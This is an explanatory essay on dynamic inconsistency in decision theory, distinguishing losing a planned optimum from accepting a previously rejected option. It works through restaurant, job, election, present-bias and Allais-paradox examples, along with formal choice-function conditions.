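# Fallible and fallacious dynamic inconsistency in sequential choice

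## What makes a series of choices dynamically inconsistent?

A series of choices is dynamically inconsistent when a person or organisation plans to do one thing at a later stage but does another when that stage arrives, even though nothing new has come to light in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have worked on the problem since the 1950s as part of decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose. It interests them because each step can look sensible to the person taking it while the steps together lead to a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who means to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers one more small indulgence first. In fallible inconsistency, an option that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal when the later stage arrives. In fallacious inconsistency,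 an option that was rejected at the start becomes acceptable at the later stage, even though an option that was acceptable at the start is still available.

### A restaurant, then a dish

A person going out to dinner usually chooses a restaurant first and then a dish. Wolitzky uses this example with three foods in *Dynamic Choice and Time-Inconsistency*, a 2015 lecture at MIT. Suppose the Harbour serves fish and steak, and the Corner serves only chicken. Before choosing a restaurant, the diner wants the healthiest meal, so she ranks fish first, chicken second and steak last.

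Theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. The tree starts at a point of choice, or decision node, and its branches run to further nodes until they end in outcomes. The diner's first node has two branches. One leads to the Corner, where she has chicken; the other leads to a second node, the table at the Harbour, where she picks fish or steak. Some trees also contain chance nodes, where the branch is determined by chance rather than by the chooser, but the diner's tree has none.

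The menu at any stage is the set of final outcomes still open to the chooser. On the pavement she can still choose any of the three dishes, so the first-stage menu, M, is {fish, steak, chicken}. Once she walks into the Harbour, the second-stage menu, N, is {fish, steak}. Chicken is then a foregone option, one that an earlier move has made unavailable.

A plan specifies what the chooser will do at every later node. Lotito's review of the field, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains that in a tree without chance nodes, a plan traces a single path from the first node to one outcome. Choosing a plan on the pavement is therefore equivalent to choosing an outcome from M.

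A choice function, C, gives the options a chooser would accept from each menu. C(M) is the set she accepts from menu M. An option is optimal if it belongs to C(M), which means only that it is acceptable given everything on the menu. Several options can be optimal at once. If the diner had liked fish and chicken equally well, and both better than steak, C(M) would have contained both fish and chicken. Given her actual preferences, C(M) = {fish}.

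In the standard economic model, the chooser has one fixed ranking of outcomes and picks the restaurant with the best dish she can get there. Wolitzky applies this model to the seven possible menus of fish, chicken and steak. The four menus that include fish are equally good. Chicken alone and chicken with steak are tied below them, and steak alone is last. Adding steak to a menu never makes it worse, because the diner won't order it. She cannot be dynamically inconsistent, because the dish she ranks highest when choosing a restaurant is still the one she ranks highest at the table, provided it is on offer there.

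### Planned choice and actual choice

Dynamic consistency is agreement between the plan made at the start and the choice made on arrival. Lotito makes this more exact. Take the plans that the chooser judged acceptable at the first node, look at the part of each that remains to be carried out at the second node, and compare it with what she judges acceptable once she is there. The two have to coincide. For a two-stage tree without chance nodes this amounts to

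C(N) = C(M) ∩ N,

where the right-hand side is the set of first-stage optima that are still available. The condition applies only when that set has something in it. If every first-stage optimum has gone, there is no original plan left to keep. For the diner at the Harbour the right-hand side is {fish}. If she orders fish, her choices are consistent. If she sits down, smells the steak and orders that, then C(N) = {steak} and they are not.

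The diner is inconsistent because she went to the Harbour and ate steak, a plan she would have rejected when she was on the pavement. A record of her movements isn't enough to establish this, because any sequence of moves fits some plan, and hers fits a good plan for someone who likes steak best.

The economist Peter Hammond once used "dynamic consistency" in a much weaker sense than usual, which can mislead. In *Rationality in Economics*, he requires only that behaviour at a node be the same whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part that starts from that node. A diner who plans on fish and eats steak meets this requirement because she eats steak on either view, and Hammond concedes that it is "almost a tautology". Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, gives the more usual sense, that planned behaviour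 matches actual behaviour. He also remarks that a theory which considers only actual behaviour at each node excludes conflict between the two by construction. The usual sense is the useful one here because it allows for that conflict.

### When the chooser learns something

Suppose the waiter mentions that the fish was frozen, and the diner orders steak instead. She isn't dynamically inconsistent, because a full plan for a tree with chance nodes covers each way events may turn out. Her full plan would have been to order fish if it was fresh and steak if it wasn't, and she is following the second part.

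Hardly anyone plans in such detail, and some news is impossible to foresee. But we can roughly check for inconsistency by imagining that the diner, while still on the pavement, knows everything she will know at the table. If she would then agree that steak is the right order at that table, her choices are consistent, and she switched only because she learned something new. The diner who gives in to the smell of steak fails this check, because she knew on the pavement how good steak smells and still wanted to order fish at the table.

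News can also be about an option or outcome that the chooser had never considered. Hammond retells the Greek myth of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, as a story about decision trees that grow. Ignorant sailors see only two outcomes, arriving early by the direct route or late after a detour, and learn too late that the direct route can end in death. The sorceress Kirke warns Odysseus about the singing, then tells him that he can stop the crew's ears with wax, and finally that he can have himself tied to the mast and listen safely. Each piece of advice adds branches to his tree. Earlier writers, Hammond among them, had treated the myth as a story about changing tastes. Both readings have some merit, because the sailors lack information, but the singing would also change the tastes of a man who knew all about it and overpower him.

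The line is hardest to draw when people are learning about their own tastes. Wolitzky describes a diner who expects to want fish, might turn out to want chicken, and has a tiny chance of wanting steak. She prefers a menu with all three to any smaller one because she will know more about what she wants when she orders. A diner who expects to be tempted by steak would instead prefer a restaurant that serves only fish to one that serves fish and steak. She ranks the restaurant with both no higher than one that serves only steak, since she would eat steak at either. Whether people try to keep options open or get rid of them is therefore some evidence of which situation they think they are in.

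A change of mind alone is weaker evidence of dynamic inconsistency. The economists Strack and Taubinsky argue that the systematic reversals most commonly found in data are not enough to reject time consistency, the usual name for dynamic consistency in research on choices made over time. They add that researchers' conclusions about time preferences can depend on assumptions that seem innocuous.

### Changed evaluation

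If the chooser's information stays the same, two things can still differ between the stages. Her evaluation may change, so that she ranks the same options differently, or her evaluation may stay the same while the menu loses some options. We can tell these apart by imagining that all of M is available again at the second stage. If the diner at the Harbour would now choose steak even with fish and chicken both on offer, her evaluation has changed. If she would still choose from M as she did on the pavement, and departs from her plan only when the menu is N, she does so because options are missing.

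The modern literature began with changes in evaluation. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955, usually cited as 1956) took up a problem that Strotz believed nobody had analysed before. A person has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period and draws up the best plan for using it. Strotz asked whether the person will follow the plan if free to reconsider it, "even though his original expectations of future desires and means of consumption are verified", and answered that in general the person will not. The quoted condition rules out new information, and Strotz also left out risk and uncertainty.

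In the model, a person standing at date τ values a path of consumption c by

∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u(c(t), t) dt.

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. Strotz's example was the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. He might give that day a high weight because it was his birthday, which stays true all year, or because it was close, which becomes more true every day. Only the second reason can disrupt a plan. The best plan spreads consumption so that a little extra at any date would add the same weighted satisfaction. But as the present moves forward, the weight on each date changes, and the same rule may then give a different division of what is left.

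In a made-up example, a person divides a stock of 190 units over three years. She weights satisfaction by 1 in the current year, 0.5 in the next and 0.4 in the one after. Satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan is proportional to the weights, and she plans to consume 100, then 50, then 40. After the first year, 90 units remain, as planned. But the second year is now the current one and has weight 1, while the third has weight 0.5, so the best division of the 90 is 60 and 30. She now prefers this to the original 50 and 40, which is still available, even though nothing has changed except that a year has passed.

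Strotz showed that in this model planning is consistent only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that the weight changes by the same proportion with each additional year. He called this the harmony case. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 satisfy the condition. The person plans to divide a stock of 175 into 100, 50 and 25, and a year later she divides the remaining 75 into 50 and 25, as planned.

In 1976 Hammond extended the problem beyond consumption and reduced it to a small decision tree without chance events. A person can refuse an addictive drug or try it, and if she tries it, she can either stop in time or carry on. At the start she ranks stopping in time first, refusing second and carrying on last. Once she has tried the drug, she is an addict and prefers to carry on. The example has the same structure as the dinner, where fish corresponds to stopping, chicken to refusing and steak to carrying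 on. Hammond later described the drug example as having one agent at the first node and an entirely different one, with different tastes, at the second.

Strotz's consumer changes over time whatever he does, whereas the drug changes only those who take it. Hammond set that difference aside. According to Lotito, his condition was that preferences reverse between the nodes and that a person who foresaw the reversal might have chosen quite a different option at the start. Hammond called this "essential inconsistency". The second half of the condition matters because some reversals would not affect the first choice. For example, a diner who liked chicken even less than steak would walk into the Harbour whether or not she foresaw what she would order.

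### Changed menu

Choices can depart from the plan even when tastes stay the same. Hammond gives a second tree, in which two people, i and j, choose together among four outcomes. They reject an outcome only if another available outcome is better for both, a rule known as the Pareto criterion. From best to worst, i ranks the outcomes b, d, a, c, and j ranks them a, c, b, d. Both prefer a to c and b to d, but they disagree on every other pair. They therefore accept a and b and reject c and d when all four outcomes are available.

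They now move to a node where only a and d remain, intending to take a. Only b ruled out d, and b is no longer available. Since i prefers d to a and j prefers a to d, the criterion no longer gives them any ground for rejecting d. In the notation of the restaurant example, C(M) = {a, b} and N = {a, d}. Consistency would require them to accept only a from N, but C(N) = {a, d}. Neither of them has learned anything or changed their preferences, and they would reject d again if b came back.

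The example depends on incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked rather than treating them as equally good. The two people have no joint ranking of a and d. A single person with two aims that she cannot weigh against each other may be in the same position. A diner with a complete and stable ranking is not, because if fish was her favourite among three dishes, it remains her favourite when the kitchen runs out of one of the others.

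### Three ways of meeting a change of mind

The harm done by a change of evaluation depends partly on whether the chooser predicts it. A naive chooser ignores her future changes of mind, so she goes to the Harbour for the fish but eats steak. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change and plans around it, so she goes to the Corner for chicken. A resolute chooser, a type the philosopher Edward McClennen formally developed in 1990, carries out her original plan despite the change. She goes to the Harbour and orders the fish, even though she would by then rather have the steak.

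## What separates fallible from fallacious inconsistency, and what rules each out?

The two labels come from Ekholm and Baker (2021), whose article *Multiple Beliefs, Dominance and Dynamic Consistency* deals with decisions over several periods by someone who must consider more than one view of the probabilities. Few other writers seem to have adopted the labels. Ekholm and Baker use them the opposite way from this report, calling the loss of an optimum "fallacious" and the acceptance of a previously rejected option "fallible".

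### Two ways for one equation to fail

Dynamic consistency requires that C(N) = C(M) ∩ N. The right-hand side is the set of first-stage optima that are still available, or surviving optima. The equation can fail because C(N) omits a surviving optimum or includes something that is not one.

A case is fallible if some option x belongs to both C(M) and N but not to C(N).

A case is fallacious if at least one optimum survives and some option y belongs to C(N) but not to C(M).

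The diner who plans on fish and orders steak meets both definitions, since she drops fish while it is still on the menu and accepts steak, which she had rejected. Most everyday examples meet both, which may be why the distinction is easy to overlook. We classify a case by comparing C(N) with the set of surviving optima.

| What the chooser accepts from N | Classification |
|---|---|
| Exactly the surviving optima | Consistent |
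| Some of the surviving optima and nothing else | Fallible only |
| All of the surviving optima and something more | Fallacious only |
| A former reject, while at least one surviving optimum drops out | Both |
| Anything at all, when no optimum survives | Second-best choice, not an inconsistency |

### Losing an optimum without gaining a reject

Suppose a chooser accepts a and b from {a, b, c} but only a from {a, b}. Her inconsistency is fallible because she no longer accepts b, although it is still available. It isn't fallacious, because the only option she now accepts was acceptable before.

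This looks odd for a single person, but a committee can easily do it. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) studies a voting rule called Split Cycle, which compares the options two at a time and records the size of each winner's majority. Sometimes the majorities run in a circle, so that every option loses to some other. The rule then discards the narrowest wins in the circle and counts the remaining wins as defeats. An option is acceptable if nothing defeats it.

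A committee of five has to choose between Athens, Bergen and Cork for a conference. Two members rank them Athens, Bergen, Cork. Two rank them Bergen, Cork, Athens, and one ranks them Cork, Athens, Bergen. Athens then beats Bergen by 3 votes to 2, Bergen beats Cork by 4 to 1, and Cork beats Athens by 3 to 2. These wins form a cycle, and Split Cycle discards the narrowest ones, which are the two by 3 to 2. That leaves only Bergen's win over Cork, so the committee accepts Athens or Bergen.

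The committee now lets its reservation in Cork lapse, which seems harmless because it was never going to choose Cork. Only Athens and Bergen remain. Athens still beats Bergen by 3 to 2, and without Cork there is no longer a circle to cast doubt on that majority. Bergen is therefore ruled out, though no member has changed their mind.

### Gaining a reject without losing an optimum

Suppose a chooser accepts {A+, B} from {A+, A, B} and {A, B} from {A, B}. Option B was optimal and still is, so the case is not fallible. But it is fallacious, because A, which she rejected at the start, is now acceptable while B is still on offer.

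A+ might be a job offer, A the same job at slightly lower pay, and B a job in a different line of work that she can't rank against either. At the start she would take A+ or B, but not A, because A+ is plainly better. She decides on B and lets A+ expire. With A+ gone, no remaining option is better than A, so she may take A.

Hammond's two people, i and j, are in the same position, with their a corresponding to B, and their b and d to A+ and A. *Rational choice*, a philosophical paper on what it takes for choices to serve a person's ends, has another version with fruit. Someone would take either apples or bananas if only those two were on offer, but would take only apples or cherries if all three were. If cherries disappear between the two stages, bananas become acceptable again and apples are still available.

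### Doing both at once

A polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake chooses medium from {small, medium, large} and small from {small, medium}. Suppose the large slice is on one tray and the other two are on another. She picks the second tray, intending to take the medium slice, but then sees that it is now the biggest available and takes the small one. She has dropped an optimum that is still available and accepted an option she had earlier rejected, so the case is both fallible and fallacious.

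Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, mention a modest cake-eater of this kind, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen. In their view, she may not be inconsistent, because we have described her options too coarsely. Each option pairs a slice with the slices it leaves for others, so "medium, with a large one left over" and "medium, with only a small one left over" are different outcomes. The outcome she planned on is no longer available at the second stage, so she is not rejecting a surviving optimum.

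That reply is fair in the guest's case, but it can be overused. If we count two outcomes as different whenever someone treats them differently, nobody is ever inconsistent. We have to settle the description of the options before we look at what the person chose, and it should mention the leftover slices only if she cares about them.

*Rational choice* gives a case that is harder to redescribe. A drinker always chooses more wine over less when she has two options, but she chooses one glass when she can have none, one or two. At a party, the host offers her one glass and, if she accepts, a second. Once she has accepted the first, her options are one glass or two, so she chooses two and rejects the single glass that was optimal at the start.

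Elections provide real examples if we treat the electorate as a single chooser. Holliday and Pacuit describe the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, which used instant runoff voting, a rule that eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers that candidate's votes to the voters' next choices. Bob Kiss won, although the ballots show that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of the other candidates, including Kiss. If Kurt Wright had dropped out and everybody had ranked the other candidates as before, Montroll would have beaten Kiss head-to-head. The city would therefore have chosen Montroll from the smaller menu, even though it chose Kiss from the larger one.

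### Which is worse?

Ekholm and Baker regard the loss of an optimum as the more severe inconsistency, because it forces the decision-maker to abandon the original strategy. When a reject merely becomes acceptable, the original strategy is still acceptable, so she can continue with it.

This is right if what matters is whether plans can be carried out, although even then it depends on the plan. If the committee had planned to go to Athens, it can still go there, so only a plan to go to Bergen is at risk.

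But the order of severity changes if we look at where the chooser ends up. In a case that is only fallible, everything she accepts at the second stage was acceptable at the first. The committee goes to Athens, which was acceptable by its original standard. In a fallacious case, she may end up with something she had rejected. The job-seeker can take two steps that each looked permissible and finish with the lower salary, although she could have had the same job at the higher one. So I would not call either kind more severe without saying whether the complaint is about broken plans or bad outcomes.

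### When every optimum has gone

A case counts as fallacious only if at least one first-stage optimum is still available. Without this proviso, the definition would cover many ordinary second-best choices. The sophisticated diner, for example, accepts chicken at the Corner, although from the full menu she would have accepted only fish. She still judges chicken worse than fish, but the fish is at another restaurant, and chicken is the best she can now get.

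The job-seeker example shows how similar fallible and fallacious inconsistency can be. If A+ and B both fall through, A is her only remaining option and taking it is second best. If only A+ falls through, B is still available and accepting A is fallacious. In both cases A becomes acceptable because A+ is gone, so why should it matter whether B is available?

B's availability matters because it lets her end up with something she approved of at the outset. Without B, she has to settle for an option she had ruled out. One could object that this is a weak reason, since B had nothing to do with why she rejected A, and she is no more able to rank the two jobs than before. But that objection bears on whether the inconsistency is a fault, not on whether her two sets of acceptable options agree.

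To tell whether a choice was second best, we therefore need to know which other options were acceptable at the start and whether the chooser could still have had any of them.

### Conditions on a stable chooser

So far C(M) and C(N) could have reflected different tastes. Suppose instead that the same choice function applies at both stages and depends only on the menu. Each kind of inconsistency then corresponds to a condition that economists have long studied for one-off choices.

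Condition alpha requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed:

if x ∈ C(M) and x ∈ N ⊆ M, then x ∈ C(N).

A fallible case is an x that belongs to C(M) and N but not to C(N). This is exactly a counterexample to alpha, so a choice function never produces fallible cases if and only if it satisfies alpha. The definition doesn't need to require separately that some optimum from C(M) remains available in N, because x does.

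It follows that a chooser is never fallible if she compares options in pairs, always compares a given pair in the same way, and accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats. If nothing in M beats x, then nothing in the smaller menu N beats it either, so x remains acceptable. This holds even if she leaves many pairs unranked. A stable chooser can be fallible only if the way she compares two options depends on what else is on the menu, as it does for the committee, the cake-eater and the drinker.

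The converse is not quite true. Brandt and Harrenstein recall Sen's 1971 result that a choice function comes from pairwise comparisons of this kind if and only if it satisfies both alpha and a condition called gamma. Gamma says that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. A chooser who satisfies alpha is never fallible but can still violate gamma, in which case their choices don't come from such comparisons.

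For fallacious cases the condition is beta-plus. If some option chosen from the large menu survives in the small one, everything chosen from the small menu must also be chosen from the large one:

if C(M) ∩ N is not empty, then C(N) ⊆ C(M).

Beta-plus fails exactly when an optimum survives and some y in C(N) is not in C(M), which is the definition of a fallacious case. So a choice function never produces fallacious cases if and only if it satisfies beta-plus.

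Putting the two conditions together gives Arrow's condition, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow:

if C(M) ∩ N is not empty, then C(N) = C(M) ∩ N.

Alpha requires the right-hand side to be contained in the left, and beta-plus requires the reverse. Arrow's condition is therefore the equation for dynamic consistency, applied to every pair of menus. Brandt and Harrenstein use another common name for it, the weak axiom of revealed preference.

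### What it takes to avoid both

Arrow showed in 1959 that a choice function satisfies his condition if and only if it always picks the top of some complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed. Picking the top of such a ranking satisfies the condition because any x that is at the top in M and still available in N is at the top in N too, and anything that ties with x in N also tied with it in M.

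For the other direction, suppose C satisfies Arrow's condition on all finite menus. Write x R y if the chooser would accept x from {x, y}. She must accept something from every pair, so R is complete. To see that R is transitive, suppose x R y and y R z but not x R z, and let T be the menu {x, y, z}.

1. If x were in C(T), Arrow's condition applied to {x, z} would make x acceptable there. It isn't, so x is not in C(T).
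2. If y were in C(T), then since x is not, Arrow's condition would make y the only option acceptable from {x, y}. But x R y, so y is not in C(T) either.
3. That leaves only z in C(T). Arrow's condition then makes z the only option acceptable from {y, z}, which contradicts y R z.

So R is transitive. It remains to show that C(M) consists of the elements of M that R ranks highest. If x is in C(M), then by Arrow's condition x is acceptable in every pair {x, y} drawn from M, so x R y for every y in M. Conversely, suppose x is in M and x R y for every y in M, and let z be an element of C(M). By Arrow's condition, C({x, z}) contains exactly those of x and z that are in C(M). Since x R z, x is in C({x, z}), so x is also in C(M).

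This makes complete consistency demanding. To be consistent, a chooser whose rule depends only on the menu must behave as if she could rank every option against every other. If her behaviour doesn't fit any such ranking, she is inconsistent on some pair of menus, either fallibly or fallaciously.

She may never meet that pair, because the conditions apply to every menu that could be drawn from the options, while a real decision tree contains only a few. The job-seeker violates beta-plus, but the violation will not show if A+ never expires or if A and A+ expire together. We can tell from the results which choosers are safe in every tree, but not how often the others get into trouble.

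### Beta and beta-plus

Textbooks more often use condition beta. Under beta, if two options are both chosen from the small menu, then either both or neither are chosen from the large one. Beta-plus implies beta. If x and y are both in C(N) and x is in C(M), then x is a surviving optimum, so by beta-plus all of C(N), including y, is in C(M).

Given alpha, the converse also holds. Suppose that x is a surviving optimum and that y is in C(N). By alpha, x is also in C(N). Since x and y are both chosen from the small menu and x is chosen from the large one, beta implies that y is chosen from the large one too. So beta rules out fallacious cases for anyone who is never fallible.

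Without alpha, beta does not rule out fallacious inconsistency. The cake-eater chooses only the small slice from {small, medium}. Beta applies only when two options are both chosen from a set, so she satisfies it trivially. She is still fallacious, because she accepts the small slice when the medium one is available. *Rational choice* argues that rationality requires neither alpha nor beta.

### When one kind brings the other with it

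We can also work out from the definitions when a case must be both fallible and fallacious. None of this depends on whether the chooser's tastes have changed.

Suppose the first-stage optimum, x, is unique and survives. If the case is fallible, x is not in C(N). The chooser must still accept something from N, and since x was the only option she accepted from M, she must now accept an option she had rejected. The case is therefore also fallacious.

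Fallacious inconsistency does not imply fallible inconsistency, because she might still accept x and come to accept y too, which she rejected earlier. For each to imply the other, she must accept exactly one option at each stage. Suppose she accepts only x from M and only y from N, and x is still available in N. If y is x, she is consistent. Otherwise, she now rejects an option she accepted earlier and accepts one she rejected earlier, so her inconsistency is both fallible and fallacious.

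Fallible and fallacious inconsistency can occur separately only when several options are acceptable at once. A case that is only fallible needs at least two surviving optima, one that is later rejected and one that remains acceptable. In a case that is only fallacious, C(N) must contain both a surviving optimum and a previously rejected option.

Ekholm and Baker report a similar pattern for decisions under uncertainty, where the two corresponding kinds of consistency are equivalent for complete orderings but differ for incomplete ones. For finite menus, the equivalence holds only if there are no ties. A diner may like fish and chicken equally when she plans the evening and slightly prefer fish when she orders. Her ranking is complete at both stages, but chicken is no longer an acceptable choice and no new option has become acceptable, so the inconsistency is only fallible.

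They also compare three ways of choosing when the probabilities are in dispute. Subjective expected utility, which averages the value of the outcomes using the chooser's own probabilities, is dynamically consistent. Minmax, which judges each option by its worst case, is dynamically inconsistent. A third rule, between these two, discards a strategy only if another does better under every belief being considered. In the terms used here, it is immune to fallible inconsistency but open to the fallacious kind.

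If we leave out learning, a strategy that nothing on the large menu dominates can't be dominated by anything on the small one, so it stays acceptable. But a dominated strategy can become acceptable when the one that dominated it is removed, as in the job-seeker's case.

### Path independence

There is a well-known condition whose name suggests that it should exclude all of this. The economist Charles Plott introduced path independence in 1973. It says that we can split a menu into two parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners, and that the result will be the same as if we had chosen from the whole menu directly. For any two menus P and Q,

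C(P ∪ Q) = C(C(P) ∪ C(Q)).

Brandt and Harrenstein cite a proof by Aizerman and Malishevski that path independence is equivalent to alpha together with what is now called the Aizerman condition:

if C(M) ⊆ N ⊆ M, then C(N) ⊆ C(M).

The Aizerman condition has the same conclusion as beta-plus, but it applies only if all the first-stage optima survive, whereas beta-plus applies if at least one does.

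The Aizerman condition and path independence both rule out the following example from Brandt and Harrenstein. A chooser prefers a to c and c to b, but has no preference between a and b. From {a, b, c} she accepts only a, since c loses to a and b loses to c. Once c is removed, nothing beats b, so she accepts both a and b. This inconsistency is fallacious because it results from removing an option she had already rejected, while a, her only first-stage optimum, remained available.

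Path independence doesn't rule out the job-seeker's fallacious behavior. If her choices from the other pairs are the natural ones, she takes A+ from {A+, A} and either option from {A+, B}. Her choices then satisfy alpha, because A+ and B, which she accepts from the full menu, are acceptable in every pair that contains them. They also satisfy the Aizerman condition, because the only smaller menu that contains both of her first-stage optima is {A+, B}, and she accepts both options from it. The problem arises at {A, B}, where the Aizerman condition doesn't apply because A+ is missing.

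We can check this against Plott's procedure. If we split the menu into {A+} and {A, B}, all three options survive the first round, because neither A nor B beats the other. In the second round, A+ beats A, leaving A+ and B. If we instead split the menu into {A+, A} and {B}, A+ beats A in the first round, and the result is the same.

Plott's procedure works because it discards only options that lose in their own part of the menu. By alpha, those options would also have lost in the full menu, so no first-stage optimum is discarded. A move in a decision tree has no such safeguard, because it can remove an option whose presence kept another from being chosen. Path independence guarantees that the choice doesn't depend on the order in which we compare options, but the choice can still depend on which options we give up.

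If there is only one first-stage optimum and it survives, then all of the first-stage optima have survived and the Aizerman condition applies. Alpha implies that the optimum is in C(N), and the Aizerman condition implies that nothing else is, so the choice is consistent. For a path-independent chooser, then, a previously rejected option can become acceptable alongside a surviving optimum only if she had at least two first-stage optima and lost at least one of them.

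### Rules that change, and rules with a memory

If a chooser always accepts exactly one option, path independence is a much stronger requirement. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) restates Plott's result that such a chooser is path independent if and only if there is a strict ranking, without ties, from which she always takes the best available option. As long as that ranking stays the same, she can't be inconsistent in either the fallible or the fallacious way.

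But these conditions don't require the ranking to stay the same. Ertemel compares one person's choices before and after a prompt to think harder about a consequence she already knew about. In one example, a household with spare income could replace a car that still works or give more to charity. Each set of choices follows an orderly ranking, but the two rankings can differ. Ertemel doesn't model decision trees or presume that the revised choice corrects a mistake. If we read the two rankings as two stages, though, a household that plans to buy the car and ends up giving the money away has lost an optimum and accepted a reject. Alpha and beta-plus hold within each stage but don't constrain how choices change between stages.

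The other assumption was that the rule depends only on the menu. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum article on artificial agents that leave some options unranked, drops this assumption. It requires that the agent continue to accept whatever it accepts now, and that it would have accepted earlier whatever it accepts later. An agent that meets these two requirements avoids both fallible and fallacious inconsistency. To meet them, the article proposes that the agent take any currently acceptable plan, provided that no other plan was strictly better than it at an earlier point. The article proves that, without uncertainty, an agent that follows this rule and reconsiders its plans at every node meets both requirements.

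This does not contradict Arrow's result, because the agent's choices no longer depend on the menu alone. It may take either A or B if it starts out with only those two options, but it may take only B if it reaches them after giving up A+.

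## When does the best plan stop being best?

A planned option can remain available but stop being acceptable. This may happen because time has passed, because of how the chooser judges risk, because other people have reacted, or because of the choice itself. Condition alpha doesn't exclude such cases. Most of those below are both fallible and fallacious, because the plan was the only acceptable one at the start.

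### A reward that comes within reach

Someone can choose either a reward worth 6 at time 1 or a reward worth 10 at time 2. She gives full weight to what she enjoys now and half weight to everything later, however much later it is. At time 0 both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5 to her, and she plans to wait for the larger one. At time 1 the smaller reward is immediate and worth 6, while the larger is still worth 5, so she takes the smaller one.

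Economists call this present bias. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used it to model people who mean to save and don't. The total value of a stream of satisfactions, seen from period t, is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here uₜ is satisfaction in period t, δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything after the present period. The example uses β = ½ and δ = 1, as Laibson (2018) does to build intuition. In 1997 he drew the curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. With those values, delaying a reward by one period reduces its value by 1% if both dates are in the future, but by about 41% if the earlier date is today.

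Exponential discounting sets β = 1, which removes the extra discount and gives the harmony case that Strotz identified. With δ = 0.9, the two rewards are worth 5.4 and 8.1 at time 0, and 6 and 9 at time 1. The larger is worth 1.5 times as much as the smaller at both times, so she waits as planned. Even great impatience causes no reversal if the discount rate is constant. With δ = 0.5, the values are 3 and 2.5 at time 0, and 6 and 5 at time 1, so she plans to take the smaller reward and does.

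Present bias doesn't always cause a reversal either. Suppose again that β = ½ and δ = 1, and that the later reward stays at 10 while the earlier one varies.

| Earlier reward | Values at time 0 (earlier, later) | Values at time 1 (earlier, later) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 5 | Consistent |
| 5 | 2.5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | Fallacious only |
| 6 | 3 and 5 | 6 and 5 | Both |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 | Fallible only |
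| 12 | 6 and 5 | 12 and 5 | Consistent |

Any value strictly between 5 and 10 produces both kinds of inconsistency. At 10, she starts out willing to take either reward and ends up willing to take only the earlier one. At 5, she starts out willing only to wait and ends up willing to do either, so an option she had rejected becomes acceptable even though all her original options are still available. These two cases depend on exact ties, so present bias will almost always produce both kinds or neither.

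### Reversals without a change of preference

A person who chooses kale for tomorrow and ice cream for today looks present-biased but may not be, as Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out in *Intertemporal Choice*. Her choices can be dynamically inconsistent even if her preferences are consistent, that is, even if she agrees at both dates about what she should do in each set of circumstances.

Temptation can have this effect. Suppose kale is worth 8 to her and ice cream 6, but having to resist ice cream that is already in the freezer lowers the value of kale by 3. Kale is then worth 8 if there is no ice cream at home and 5 if there is. At the supermarket she doesn't buy ice cream, but she already thinks that if somebody else put a tub in her freezer, she should eat it. If somebody does, she eats it without having changed her mind.

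Her case resembles the polite cake-eater's. Once the tub is in the freezer, she can no longer have kale without a struggle, so she isn't rejecting an optimal plan that is still available. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for both her and the person with present bias, because "bias" would prejudge the behaviour as a mistake.

### A gamble seen before and after the draw

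Reversals can also come from the way a person judges risk, even if no time passes. Suppose someone has an 89% chance of leaving with nothing and an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the certain million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, while planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, since 10/11 of 11% is 10%. Many people prefer the plan to gamble, because the chances are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. On reaching the choice, many would rather have the certain million.

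Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, weights the value of each prize by its probability and so rules out this combination. If $1 million is worth 100 to her and $5 million is worth 120, the two plans are worth 11 and 12 before the draw, and the two options are worth 100 and about 109 after it. The later figures are the earlier ones divided by 0.11, the probability of reaching the choice, and dividing both by the same positive number can't change their order.

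Suppose instead that she exaggerates small chances and is put off by anything short of certainty. She treats an 11% chance as 20%, a 10% chance as 19%, and a 10/11 chance as 75%. Before the draw, the plan to take the million is worth 20 to her and the plan to gamble is worth 22.8. After the draw, the million is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 90. She then takes the million she had planned to refuse, so the case is both fallible and fallacious.

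The numbers could be adjusted so that she gambles on arrival too, but some people who share her general outlook would still break their plans. The example comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In another version of the puzzle, the 89% branch pays $1 million instead of nothing, so planning to take the million guarantees it, while planning to gamble adds a 1% risk of getting nothing. Many people who plan to gamble in the first tree plan to take the million in this one. But once they reach the choice, they face the same two options in both trees. If they consider only what lies ahead, they will choose the same way in both and break one of their plans.

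The check used on the diner, which was to imagine that she had known everything in advance, gives the wrong answer here. If this person had known that she would reach the choice, she would have planned to take the million, so she would pass the check. But that knowledge removes the risk under which she made her plan. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses a better test, comparing what the person does when she reaches the choice with what she would choose if she had to bind herself before the draw.

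### Does a risk still count once it is over?

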